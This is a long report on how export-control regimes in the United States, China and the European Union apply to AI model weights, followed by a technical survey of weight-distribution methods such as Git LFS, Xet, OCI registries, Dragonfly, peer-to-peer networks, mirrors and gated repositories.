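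Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government withdrew the directive a week later, so the courts may never decide the point. The position is clearer for people who handle weights, because the Harvard essay accepts that access to the weights themselves probably is a release. A laboratory with a strong unpublished model should therefore know which foreign staff can open the files, and be able to cut off only those people. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it lost all of them for 18 days.

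A developer also cannot look up everything the US government expects. According to Conner (2026), the Trump administration has come to license AI models in practice, but had still not published its framework for them in mid-October. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing a model with foreign governments.

### The American response to Kimi K3

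Five weeks after the June directive on exporting American models, the dispute was over a Chinese model entering the United States. People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, was the largest open model in the world. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable and of obtaining restricted NVIDIA chips, some of them in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already raised the possibility of sanctions and an Entity List designation. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that by late August the company was negotiating to put K3 on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds for up to 30% of the revenue.

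Bessent's two threats would have very different effects. The Entity List restricts what people send to a listed company, not what they download from it. Zhipu (now Z.ai), the company behind GLM-5.3, has been on the list since January 2025, and Americans can still download its weights. A listing would mainly make it harder for Moonshot to buy American chips and software. An American company would probably also need a licence to send its own unpublished code to Moonshot, for example to get help adapting K3.

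Treasury sanctions reach further because they can forbid Americans to do any business with the target. An American cloud provider's revenue-sharing deal with the target would then be illegal without permission. Whether sanctions can block free downloads is less clear. The Berman Amendment to the main sanctions statute stops the government from blocking "informational materials" such as books and films, and no court has settled whether model weights qualify. Anyone planning to pay a foreign developer should search the sanctions lists on the day of the payment.

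Other proposals concern companies inside the United States. Lawfare, a national security law publication, describes a push to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations responded with a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. A liable host would need to know which models everything it stores was derived from, which is difficult because so many American releases are modified Chinese models under new names. Bans on government use are simpler. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. These bans apply only to the agencies concerned and their staff, so private companies can still download the model.

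On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, for which they had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor programming tool. They found that Chinese open models are widely used across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models. Much of this use is hard to track. The committees compare the models to Huawei equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012 and which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They think the models will be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

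The committee report's recommendations fall under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing what is running, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. None amounts to a ban on downloading. A committee report does not change anyone's legal duties, but a company that uses Chinese models might sensibly start an inventory of them before a law requires one.

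### Are weights speech?

Any American licence requirement for publishing weights would face a constitutional objection. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission to publish, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument for protecting weights is weaker, because nobody writes them by hand and nobody can read billions of numbers to learn what another person thinks. In favour of protection, researchers study weights and publish them to share results, and language models are built to produce text.

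Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, regards it as an open question whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set out these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case: a short deadline for the censor, the burden of proof on the government, and a quick decision by a judge. Including them would burden the government little if courts later ruled that weights aren't speech, and could save the licensing system if courts ruled that they are. A confidential letter that takes effect within hours, like the one in June, falls far short of this standard.

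### China: registration now, licences later

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the part listing prohibited technologies is much shorter than the part listing restricted ones. The catalogue is relevant to model weights because of Announcement No. 48, which the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry issued on 16 October 2026. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), proposes additions to the catalogue and requires exporters to register exports of the same technologies in the meantime. News headlines tended to merge these two measures.

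The registration duty applied from the day of the announcement, including to exports already under way, and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. An exporter must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add further cases by notice. The form records the sender, recipient, destination, purpose and amount of money involved. The announcement includes no approval step, and exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

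The draft catalogue would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Under its annex, a large model's weights become restricted if any one of three things is true:

- the developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- the model ranks among the top ten in the world.

A developer can work out the first two from its own records, but its rank depends on competitors and may change between signing a contract and delivering the files.

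Some models would be banned from export outright, whatever their size. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The ministry also wants to ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code, and to restrict those for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. It might be unclear whether these entries cover a general model that is good at hacking.

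China's existing regulations require two approvals to export restricted technology. The exporter must obtain a letter of intent before negotiating seriously with the foreign customer, then take the signed contract back to the ministry for the licence. This would be slow for a model that is out of date within months.

Open release faces much lighter controls. In MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), official answers from the same day, the ministry's spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, which in effect let exporters report and ship at once. Technology that is already public is exempt. Kimi K3 exceeds the 2-trillion limit, but the controls don't cover it because Moonshot published it before the announcement. A successor of the same size published after the catalogue took effect would need the automatic licence. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*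 (2026) also reports this distinction between past and future releases.

The announcement is less clear about new open releases during the interim period. An open licence permits use abroad, which suggests that the developer must register the release. But the form requires a recipient and a country, and a public download has no particular recipient. A developer whose model meets one of the three tests should ask the ministry before uploading the files, as the spokesperson invited companies to do.

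The spokesperson also distinguished access from transfer, a distinction American lawyers are still arguing about. Under the draft, a Chinese company exports a restricted model if it installs the model on machines abroad, but not if it only lets foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. If the machines are in the company's own overseas cloud, it can get an automatic licence, because the ministry considers the risk fairly controllable. Installing the model on a foreign customer's servers would normally require the full procedure. The ministry places "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices outside the controls, even though some weights leave China that way.

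### European Union: duties on the provider

The EU does not require an export licence to publish model weights. Its export law, the Dual-Use Regulation, controls listed goods, software and technology with military uses. The list has no entry for general language models, and it exempts software and technology in the public domain. An exporter of an unpublished model should still check for embargoes and military customers, and should read the entries on intrusion software if the model is built for hacking. Sending a copy from Frankfurt to Dublin is not an export, because it stays inside the single market.

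Most of the work comes from the AI Act, which places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider is the person or company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Free downloads count, and a developer doesn't need an office in Europe. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set a rough lower limit of 10^23 training operations for a model that generates text, images or video. Every provider above that has four basic duties:

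- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

A free and open-source model is exempt from the first two if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required, and many open developers would find the summary the most awkward of the four. The licence must also be properly open. Under the guidelines, a developer loses the exemption if it limits use to research or makes large commercial users negotiate separately. The House committees noted that newer Chinese licences contain terms of the latter kind, so those developers may have to give the EU full documentation for models they advertise as open.

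The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market. The open-source exemption does not cover such models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. Protecting the weights makes little sense once they are public, but the duty still applies before release. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

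Suppose a company in Lyon downloads a model that an American or Chinese developer put on a hub. The developer, not the hub, is the model's provider. If the company sells a product that uses the model, it is responsible for the product under the Act's other rules but doesn't take on the provider's duties for the model. However, if the developer has clearly excluded the EU from its licence, the company that brings the model into the EU inside its own product becomes the provider. It then takes on duties it may be unable to fulfil, such as describing training data it has never seen.

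Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change is large. The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original, and the new provider's duties cover only the modification. Hardly any of the fine-tuned versions on hubs come near that threshold.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order them to withdraw a model from the market. A foreign laboratory without European staff or income could ignore such fines and orders for some time. Non-EU providers normally have to appoint a representative in the EU whom the Commission can contact, but providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are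 also exempt from this requirement.

### One model under three regimes

Take a model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Many large models work like this: they send each token through only a small part of the network. The developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A standard estimate of the computing is

6 × active parameters × training tokens = 6 × 32×10^9 × 15×10^12 ≈ 2.9×10^24 operations.

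The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs on each active weight for each token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes about four.

The result is about 35 times below 10^26 and 3.5 times below 10^25. Putting the total number of parameters into the formula gives 9×10^25, which is far over the European threshold and almost at the Chinese one. The formula also leaves out later training stages and any text the developer generated with other models, which the Commission counts. The model would cross the European threshold only if these added about two and a half times the compute of the original training.

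| | Publishing the weights | Sending a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | no licence | no listed control; check destination, recipient, use and any letter from BIS |
| China, interim rules | no duty, or possibly registration if in the global top ten | no duty, or registration if in the top ten |
| China, draft catalogue | no licence, or an automatic one if in the top ten | no licence, or usually a full one if in the top ten |
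| European Union | copyright policy and training summary | all four basic duties if the customer is in the EU |

Each row assumes that the developer is exporting from that country or, for the EU, supplying users there. The result for the United States would have been the same while 4E091 existed, because the model is too small to fall under it. In China the model is under the limits for computing and size, but it could still be controlled because of its rank. A small laboratory with a very efficient training method could therefore need a full licence for a private sale that a less efficient competitor, with a larger model just under both limits, could make without one.

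European users can, in practice, modify this model freely. A third of the computing used for the original training is 9.6×10^23 operations, enough to train all the active weights on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens uses one five-thousandth of that.

### Where controls can work

Khawam argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The first claim is hardly in doubt. A licence rule for public files would force hubs to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, as an article in the online law publication Just Security points out. That would end open access and still do little about domestic misuse.

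The second half depends on the chokepoint. The tightest chokepoint is the developer's own server, where the June directive cut off worldwide access to two models within hours. The directive was also clumsy, and a US directive can do this only to a company subject to US law.

FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strong controls, lists chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and knowledge of how to build models. The record of controls is mixed. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for a year and a half when it released GLM-5.3, the most capable open model for hacking at the time. If Kratsios is right about the chips in Thailand, Moonshot also got around the controls, though that would suggest it still needed American hardware. Another article in Just Security concludes that controls may gain time but can't determine who leads in AI while models spread openly. The gap of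 four to seven months between open and closed models in hacking tests is consistent with that conclusion, but it doesn't show that controls caused the delay, since nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved with all the chips they wanted.

Hosting is a more promising chokepoint for very large models. Most companies would rather rent a model the size of Kimi K3 from a cloud provider than buy the machines to run it, so rules for three American providers would affect a large share of K3's business customers in the United States. Those rules would not restrict a criminal group with its own servers, or smaller models that run on a single machine.

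Khawam's claim therefore holds up fairly well, but the best chokepoint for an open model is just before its first publication, and only the developer's own government can act then. For most of the strongest open models, that government is China's, and under its draft they would get a licence almost automatically.

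## Moving the files between hubs, clouds and countries

Once the law allows a transfer, someone has to send the files. File sizes are in bytes and network speeds in bits per second, so multiply the size by eight and divide by the speed. For a 70 GB model on a fast office connection:

70 GB × 8 ÷ 1 Gbit/s = 560 seconds

Nine minutes is tolerable for one machine but not for two hundred, or for a team that publishes a new version every day. Most of the methods below save time by not resending data the recipient already has, or by splitting the work among several senders. They also differ in who can see a download and who can stop it.

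### Git with large-file storage

Hubs took their pointer files, the small stand-ins for weights in a Git repository, from an extension called Git LFS (Large File Storage). As *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* explains, the pointer records only the version of the LFS format, the SHA-256 hash of the real file (SHA-256 is a standard way of computing hashes) and the file's size. A download has four steps:

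1. The user's program copies the Git repository, which is quick because it holds only small files and pointers.
2. The program reads the hash in each pointer and asks the hub for the matching file, adding the user's access token if the repository is private or gated.
3. The hub checks the user's permission and replies with a web address on its storage servers.
4. The program downloads the whole file from that address and puts it where the pointer was.

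LFS treats every file as a single unit. Someone who corrects one line of metadata in an 8 GB GGUF file has to upload all 8 GB again, and the hub stores both versions in full. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) gives this waste as a reason for replacing LFS.

The hub can log the account, network address and time of each request, and can refuse any request. Neither the hub nor the developer can see the recipient copy the files to a colleague's disk, and every other method in this section has the same limitation.

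Hugging Face has since moved away from LFS. According to its *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025), the company moved 500,000 repositories with 20 petabytes of data to its new system, Xet, in six months, and made Xet the default for new users in May 2025. Older programs still work through a "bridge", described in the company's *Backward Compatibility with LFS*, which reassembles the file and gives the program a single address, as LFS would have done.

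### Xet: sending only the new pieces

Xet cuts files into chunks of about 64 KB and stores each distinct chunk once, however many files contain it. For this to work, Xet has to cut the same data in the same places every time.

Hugging Face's documentation page *Deduplication* uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" to show how an insertion affects fixed-size chunks. If you cut the sentence every six characters and insert "very" before "lazy", the text after the insertion shifts relative to the cuts, and three of the eight chunks change. In a large file, one small insertion near the start could change almost every chunk. Content-defined chunking places the cuts according to the data instead, in this example after "quick", "fox" and "over". The insertion doesn't move those cuts, so only the last of the four chunks changes.

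On real files, the program keeps a running 64-bit number. For each new byte, it doubles the number, adds a fixed value assigned to that byte, and keeps only the lowest 64 bits. It makes a cut when the top 16 bits are all zero, which happens by chance about once in 2^16 = 65,536 bytes. Doubling pushes each byte out of the number after 64 steps, so the cuts depend on nearby data, not on the position in the file. The program also keeps every chunk between 8 KB and 128 KB, except that the last chunk in a file can be shorter.

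An upload then goes as follows:

1. The uploader's program cuts the file and computes a 32-byte hash of each chunk.
2. It works out which chunks the hub already has. It checks the current upload and its records of earlier ones, then asks the hub about the first chunk of each file and roughly one in a thousand of the others. If one matches, the hub returns a list of the chunks stored near it, since these are probably in the new file too.
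3. It packs the new chunks into blocks of up to 64 MB and uploads the blocks.
4. It uploads a list that shows how to rebuild each file from the blocks.

Grouping chunks into blocks keeps the number of stored objects manageable. Hugging Face calculated in *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025) that the hub's 45 petabytes at the time could have produced 690 billion chunks, and that blocks reduce the number of entries by a factor of about 1,000. A 70 GB model has about 1.1 million chunks, which fit into roughly 1,050 blocks.

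To download a file, the user's program sends the file's hash to the hub. The hub checks that the user has permission and returns an ordered list of pieces of blocks, with a temporary web address for each download. The program fetches several pieces at once, usually from a content delivery network (servers around the world that keep copies close to users), and joins the chunks in order. It doesn't need to download again any chunks it kept from an earlier version.

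Every chunk, block and file has a hash. The program computes a block's hash by hashing its chunks' hashes in small groups, then hashing the results until one value is left. It computes the file's hash in nearly the same way. A program that checks each chunk can find a damaged one immediately and fetch it again, instead of discovering the error after downloading 70 GB.

With Xet, the hub decides whether to allow a download when it hands out the list of blocks and their temporary addresses. Those addresses can keep working for minutes or hours, and a company's own network equipment may keep copies of the blocks. If Hugging Face closes a repository, it can refuse new downloads at once, but someone who got the list a few minutes earlier may still be able to finish downloading.

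Sharing chunks between repositories also leaks a little information. If a gated model and a public one contain the same chunk, the hub stores it only once. An uploader who already has that chunk can find out that the hub has it too, but not which repository it belongs to. Someone with a leaked file could use this to confirm that the hub stores the original. A hub can prevent this by leaving the chunks of very sensitive models out of the shared index.

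### The draft that would let others use Xet

The Internet-Draft *XET* (2026) describes the chunking, hashes and file formats in enough detail for others to build compatible programs and servers. Frank Denis, an independent contributor, based it on Hugging Face's software and documentation. He submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

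This Internet-Draft is not yet a standard, and anyone can submit one. The June 2026 version expires on 31 December 2026 unless Denis replaces it. Small details are still changing. In the December 2025 version, for example, an empty file had a different hash, and the 64 MB limit applied to a block after packing rather than to the data inside it. A program that follows one version could therefore reject a block or hash that is valid under another. The draft also recommends, but does not require, that programs check hashes on download, so a program could follow it and still accept a damaged file.

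A stable standard would make it easier to move to another host without changing software. But a new host would start with no stored chunks, so the first upload of each model would take the full time.

### Do related models really share 95% of their data?

JFrog, a company that sells registry software, writes that a model family may share 95% of its weights across dozens of variants. If the recipient of the 70 GB model already had 95% of its chunks, only 3.5 GB would have to travel:

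70 GB × 5% × 8 ÷ 1 Gbit/s = 28 seconds

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption rarely holds for a retrained model. Full retraining slightly changes most of the weights, and a chunk counts as new if even one of its weights changes.

Changing a small share of the weights can still mean sending almost the whole file again. In JFrog's other example, 2% of the weights in a 50 GB model change, and only the changed chunks have to move. A 64 KB chunk holds 32,768 weights of 16 bits each. If the changed weights are spread evenly, an average chunk contains about 655 of them, so practically every chunk changes. Even with an average of one changed weight per chunk, only about 37% of chunks would stay the same. The saving therefore depends mostly on where the changes are. It is large if the developer left whole layers untouched, and close to zero if the same number of changes is scattered through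 the model.

The measurements agree with this. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,742 Hugging Face repositories, mostly versions of Qwen, Mistral and Llama models, totalling 20.16 TB. Removing repeated chunks saved 12.1%. Most of the repeated chunks came from unchanged tensors, which are blocks of weights such as one matrix in a layer. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sampled 2,890 models and found that storing identical tensors only once cut storage by 10.6%, from 44.86 TB to 40.11 TB.

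The table applies these and other savings to the 70 GB example.

| Data and method | Saving | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse | 0% | 560 s |
| 1,742 repositories, identical files | 3.8% | 539 s |
| 2,890 models, identical tensors | 10.6% | 501 s |
| 1,742 repositories, identical chunks | 12.1% | 492 s |
| 29 compressed versions of one Gemma model, chunks | 49% | 284 s |
| Second version of GPT-2's weights, chunks (estimate) | 75% | 139 s |
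| JFrog's claim | 95% | 28 s |

These are savings in storage, so the times assume that the recipient already has all the other data in the sample. A company that downloads its first model saves much less. The Gemma and GPT-2 figures come from Hugging Face, which picked favourable cases to demonstrate its system. Hugging Face also reported savings of 30–85% for some fine-tuned models and for many checkpoints, the intermediate versions that developers save during training.

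Hugging Face reports that the upload time for the Gemma repository fell from 509 to 258 minutes at 50 MB/s, but those times fit 50 megabits per second, an eighth of that speed. At 50 megabytes per second, the saving would be about half an hour instead of four hours. The ratio between the two times is still correct.

Cutting the file into chunks also takes time, though only for the uploader. Wang and colleagues measured 52 MB/s for an open-source chunking program. At that speed, chunking a 70 GB file would take about 22 minutes, more than twice as long as sending the whole file at 1 Gbit/s. Hugging Face's program may be much faster, since it uses a different chunking method and can process several files at once.

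Delta compression exploits the similarity between models better by storing the difference between a retrained model and a close relative. Retraining mostly changes the last few bits of each weight, so the differences compress well even when hardly any chunks match. After removing identical tensors, Lan and colleagues saved a further 70.5% this way. With both savings, a recipient who already had the related models would need about 148 seconds for a typical 70 GB model. Savings came close to 100% for individual models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 families, but the average is still well below JFrog's figure.

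A saving of 95% or more is realistic for small edits, such as a corrected chat template inside a GGUF file. Developers who retrain a model can also publish an adapter instead of a full set of weights. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 388 of the 1,742 repositories were adapters, and together took up 20 GB, less than 0.1% of the data. For a team that sends out frequent updates, adapters will often save more time than any chunking system.

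### OCI artifacts: shipping models like software

Many companies already run container registries, which store programs packaged with everything they need to run. The Open Container Initiative (OCI) defines the package format, and an OCI artifact can hold a model instead of a program. Qi, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads*, describe the procedure with open-source tools that they help maintain:

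1. An engineer lists the model's files in a short text file, which a tool called modctl can generate.
2. The tool turns each file into a layer and computes its digest, a SHA-256 hash. It then writes a manifest, which lists the type, digest and size of every layer. The types come from ModelPack, a shared format that lets other software tell weights from settings, program code and documentation.
3. The engineer uploads the artifact to a registry such as Harbor and gives it a tag, a readable label such as "v1".
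4. Harbor copies the artifact to registries in other places.
5. The machines that will run the model download it from the nearest registry.

A tag is a label that someone can move to another artifact unless the registry locks it. The manifest's digest is tied to one artifact because it is computed from a list that includes the digests of all the layers. Changing one byte in a weight file therefore changes the digests of both its layer and the manifest.

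A model's name guarantees even less about the files' contents. Qi and colleagues give an example manifest for a model called "qwen2.5-0.5b", but its two weight layers total 9.3 GB, about nine times what half a billion 16-bit weights would need. They probably pasted in the output for a different model. The registry would accept the manifest either way, because it checks the layers against their digests but not against the name.

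Harbor can automatically copy new artifacts to another registry. It skips layers that the other registry already has, but each layer is a whole file, so a small change to a file means sending all of it again. An administrator might set up this copying to speed up a service for customers in Singapore, and so also send every future model out of the country. For models that need an export licence or registration, the copying rule should cover only artifacts that someone has cleared for that destination.

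Companies often run models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and supervises programs across many machines. Kubernetes can attach an OCI artifact containing the weights to a program as a read-only folder. Several programs on one machine can share the folder, so the machine needs only one copy of the weights. Engineers can also update the model without rebuilding the program that runs it.

The published example for this step refers to the model by the tag "v1" and configures Kubernetes to download it only if the machine doesn't already have it. If someone moves the tag to a new version, new machines will fetch the new weights while old ones keep using the old weights, and both will show the tag "v1". Engineers can avoid this mismatch by using the digest instead of the tag.

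The company that runs the registry can see every upload, download and deletion in Harbor's log and decide which staff and machines may download. It can also block a model for everyone who depends on the registry, but machines that have already downloaded the model keep their copy until someone removes it.

### A company's own copy of a public hub

A company can also put a registry between its staff and a hub. The first time an employee requests a model, the registry fetches it from the hub and keeps a copy, which it uses to serve later requests. JFrog's registry does this for Xet downloads, storing only the parts of blocks that someone has requested. JFrog reports that repeat downloads are up to 3.7 times as fast.

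The company gets a much more detailed log than the hub does. JFrog advertises that 500 engineers look like a single client to Hugging Face, and that an administrator can enter one set of credentials for gated models so that employees don't have to accept the terms individually. The developer then has one name on its list for hundreds of users, who may never read the terms they are supposed to follow.

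The company's registry keeps its copy even if the developer deletes the original. This protects the company's products from outages and sudden deletions, but a developer who withdraws a dangerous version has to rely on the company to notice the withdrawal and delete its copy.

### Dragonfly: peer-to-peer delivery inside an organisation

In peer-to-peer delivery, machines that have received part of a file pass it on to others. Dragonfly, which began at Alibaba as a way to distribute container images, does this within an organisation's network. On the website of CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes and Dragonfly, the engineer Pavan Madduri explains how it fetches models:

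1. An engineer asks for a model with an address that begins with "hf://" for Hugging Face or "modelscope://" for ModelScope. The request can include an access token and a particular revision.
2. One machine, the seed, starts downloading the files from the hub in small pieces.
3. A scheduler tells the other machines where they can get each piece.
4. The machines exchange pieces while the seed is still downloading, so nobody has to wait for it to finish.

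Suppose 200 machines need a 130 GB model. If each one downloads it from the hub, 26 TB passes through the company's internet connection, which takes about 58 hours at 1 Gbit/s. With Dragonfly, only about 130 GB comes from the hub, which takes about 17 minutes. Madduri's figure of a 99.5% reduction comes from this arithmetic, not from a measurement. Every machine still has to receive 130 GB over the internal network, so the total time also depends on that network's speed. Qi and colleagues say that Dragonfly has used 70–80% of each machine's bandwidth in large AI clusters, but they give no details of the test.

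The hub can refuse the seed's request, but once the files are inside the organisation's network, the hub cannot monitor or stop copying between machines. The organisation can do both, using Dragonfly's logs and its own network rules. It can also load the seed by hand and distribute the model on a network with no internet connection, in which case the hub receives no request from the seed.

### Public peer-to-peer networks

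Noema Atlas is an open-source program that lets anyone exchange model weights directly with strangers. According to AI-Radar, its makers were responding to fears that a government might restrict access to certain models, particularly Chinese ones. The site also mentions the withdrawal of Fable in June 2026, but Anthropic had never published Fable's weights, so there were no files for a network to share.

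A user asks Noema Atlas for a file by its hash rather than its location. The program looks for other users who have the file, connects to them directly where possible, and checks the data as it arrives. If nobody nearby has the file, the program can download it from Hugging Face or a mirror. By default, it then offers files from public sources to other users. Files from private or gated repositories stay on the user's machine until the user chooses to share them.

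People can also import a model that Hugging Face has removed, add a title and a licence, and share it again. The program checks the data, but the user must decide whether sharing it is legal. Because sharing is automatic, a person who only wanted to download a model may end up distributing it, which could breach the licence or a company's own rules. Organisations should turn off automatic sharing unless someone has approved it.

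No single company can shut down such a network. Users who exchange files directly can usually see each other's network addresses, but nobody has a complete list of downloads. The leaked LLaMA weights spread over such a network. Noema Atlas is still at an early stage. A rarely shared model will be slow to download or unavailable if the few people who have it are offline.

### Mirrors and publication on a second hub

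Hugging Face became unreachable from mainland China in 2023, so users there need another source, such as a mirror. To use a mirror, they typically change only the address from which the download program fetches models.

The operator of the mirror can log every request and block any model. If the mirror keeps its own copies, the hub may be unable to count their downloads, and models deleted from the hub may remain available. A mirror can also serve outdated or altered files. Gated models need particular care, because a program that sends the user's access token to the mirror lets the operator use the user's account.

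Developers can instead publish on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, as Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek do. The developer then controls both accounts, gets usage figures from both sites and can correct or remove files on either, but has to remember to make every change on both.

Dragonfly's two kinds of address make it easy to switch between the hubs, and the repository often has the same name on both. A shared name doesn't prove that the same people run the two accounts, or that both hold the latest version. Each hub also has its own revision history, so a revision identifier from one may not exist on the other. To check whether two copies are the same, users have to compare the files' hashes.

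### Choosing a method

| Method | Speed | Dependence on one host | Who can trace downloads | Who can block them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git LFS | whole files, even after small changes | hub | hub | hub |
| Xet | only new chunks, several at once | hub | hub | hub, after a short delay |
| OCI registry | whole layers, from a nearby copy | company's registry | company | company |
| Dragonfly | close to internal network speed | hub, for the first copy | company; hub sees one download | hub at first, then company |
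| Noema Atlas | depends on who is online | none | nobody completely | nobody completely |
| Mirror | depends on distance and load | mirror, plus hub for new files | mirror operator | mirror operator |

An organisation that has to account for every copy should run its own registry, refer to models by digest and allow replication only to approved places. Dragonfly can then deliver the model to many machines without much loss of control. A developer who wants a public model to stay available should publish it on two hubs rather than one, and a public peer-to-peer network is even harder to shut down.

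None of these logs tracks a model once someone has altered it and uploaded it again. Hubs rely on uploaders to name the original, but only 25.8% of the 2.75 million Hugging Face repositories that Lan and colleagues examined in March 2026 did so. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% named no original, and some of the existing entries are wrong because people copy them from other repositories.

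Comparing the weights themselves can fill some of the gaps. Wang and colleagues used the number of bits that differ per weight between two models to decide whether they belong to the same family, with 93.5% accuracy. That is good enough to find models that are likely related, but an investigator would want more evidence before accusing someone of breaking a licence.

### What a matching hash proves

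All of these methods can use hashes to check the files. The recipient's program computes the hash of what arrived and compares it with the expected value. If the two match, the copy is exact for all practical purposes, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 or BLAKE3 hash (Xet and Noema Atlas use BLAKE3), and the chance of an accidental match is negligible.

But a matching hash doesn't show who made the file or whether it is safe. Suppose someone downloads a DeepSeek model, retrains it to recommend a fraudulent investment site, and uploads it under a similar name. The hub computes a correct hash for the altered file, so the check succeeds for everyone who receives an exact copy from a mirror or peer. When AI-Radar calls the weights on Noema Atlas "verified", it can only mean that they match their hash.

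A recipient can detect a file that a mirror has altered by checking it against a hash from the developer's own website. If the mirror also supplies the hash, it can change both, so the comparison would reveal only transmission errors. A signature is more convenient because it ties the hash to the developer's key or identity wherever the file came from.

Hashes can differ even when the weights are identical, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Xet's file hash differs from the SHA-256 hash of the same file, and if a developer splits the same weights into twenty files on one hub and forty on another, none of the file hashes will match.

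## Controlling who can download

People who publish weights may want to know who downloads them, or to keep some users out. On a hub, they can set up a gate, which is software that sends files only to approved users. They can also attach a licence, which does not prevent downloads but gives them grounds to sue anyone who breaks its terms. Restricted models often have both, and the two can exclude different people.

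### How a gated repository works

Repositories on Hugging Face have no gate unless the publisher adds one. Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a page of its documentation, describes the procedure:

1. The publisher turns on access requests and chooses automatic or manual approval. It can add questions about the user's employer, country or purpose, and boxes to tick, such as a promise of non-commercial use.
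2. The user logs in with a browser and sends a request, which always gives the publisher their username and email address.
3. With automatic approval, the default, the user gets access immediately. With manual approval, the publisher accepts or rejects each person, or writes a script to do it. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, people had to apply on Meta's own website.
4. The user's download program sends an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The hub checks that the account it belongs to has access.
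5. The publisher can withdraw access at any time without notice. It can reject the user permanently, or reset the request so that the user has to accept the terms and apply again.

The hub therefore requires only that each download use a token from an approved account. Withdrawing access stops further downloads, including later versions, but doesn't affect files the user already has. The publisher can export a list of users with their names, email addresses and when their requests were made and reviewed. The list doesn't record downloads, so after a leak the publisher can't use it to tell which approved users had downloaded the files.

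On Hugging Face, approval always goes to individuals, not organisations, but paying customers can use a single approval for a collection of models. The publisher's own staff normally don't need approval. A separate setting requires them to apply too, except for administrators and the person who created the repository. A laboratory that has to keep unpublished weights from some of its foreign staff should therefore check who its administrators are.

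Nobody has to verify the answers on the form, but having to fill it in probably puts some people off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that after a hub deletes a model, casual malicious users struggle to find another copy, though motivated ones can still get one. A gate also leaves a record that a named account accepted the terms, which could help the publisher in court.

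### How the main services compare

Besides Hugging Face and ModelScope, publishers can use Kaggle (Google's data science site), NGC (NVIDIA's catalogue of software for its chips) or the library of Ollama, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Cloud providers also have their own catalogues, such as Amazon's SageMaker JumpStart. Hugging Face's entries in the table follow its documentation. The other entries describe how the services have usually worked, so publishers should check the current rules.

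| Service | Who can upload for the public | What a downloader has to do | Private sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | anyone with an account | nothing for open models; log in, share contact details and sometimes wait for gated ones | private repositories; finer staff groups for paying organisations |
| ModelScope | account holders, subject to China's real-identity rules | usually nothing | private repositories |
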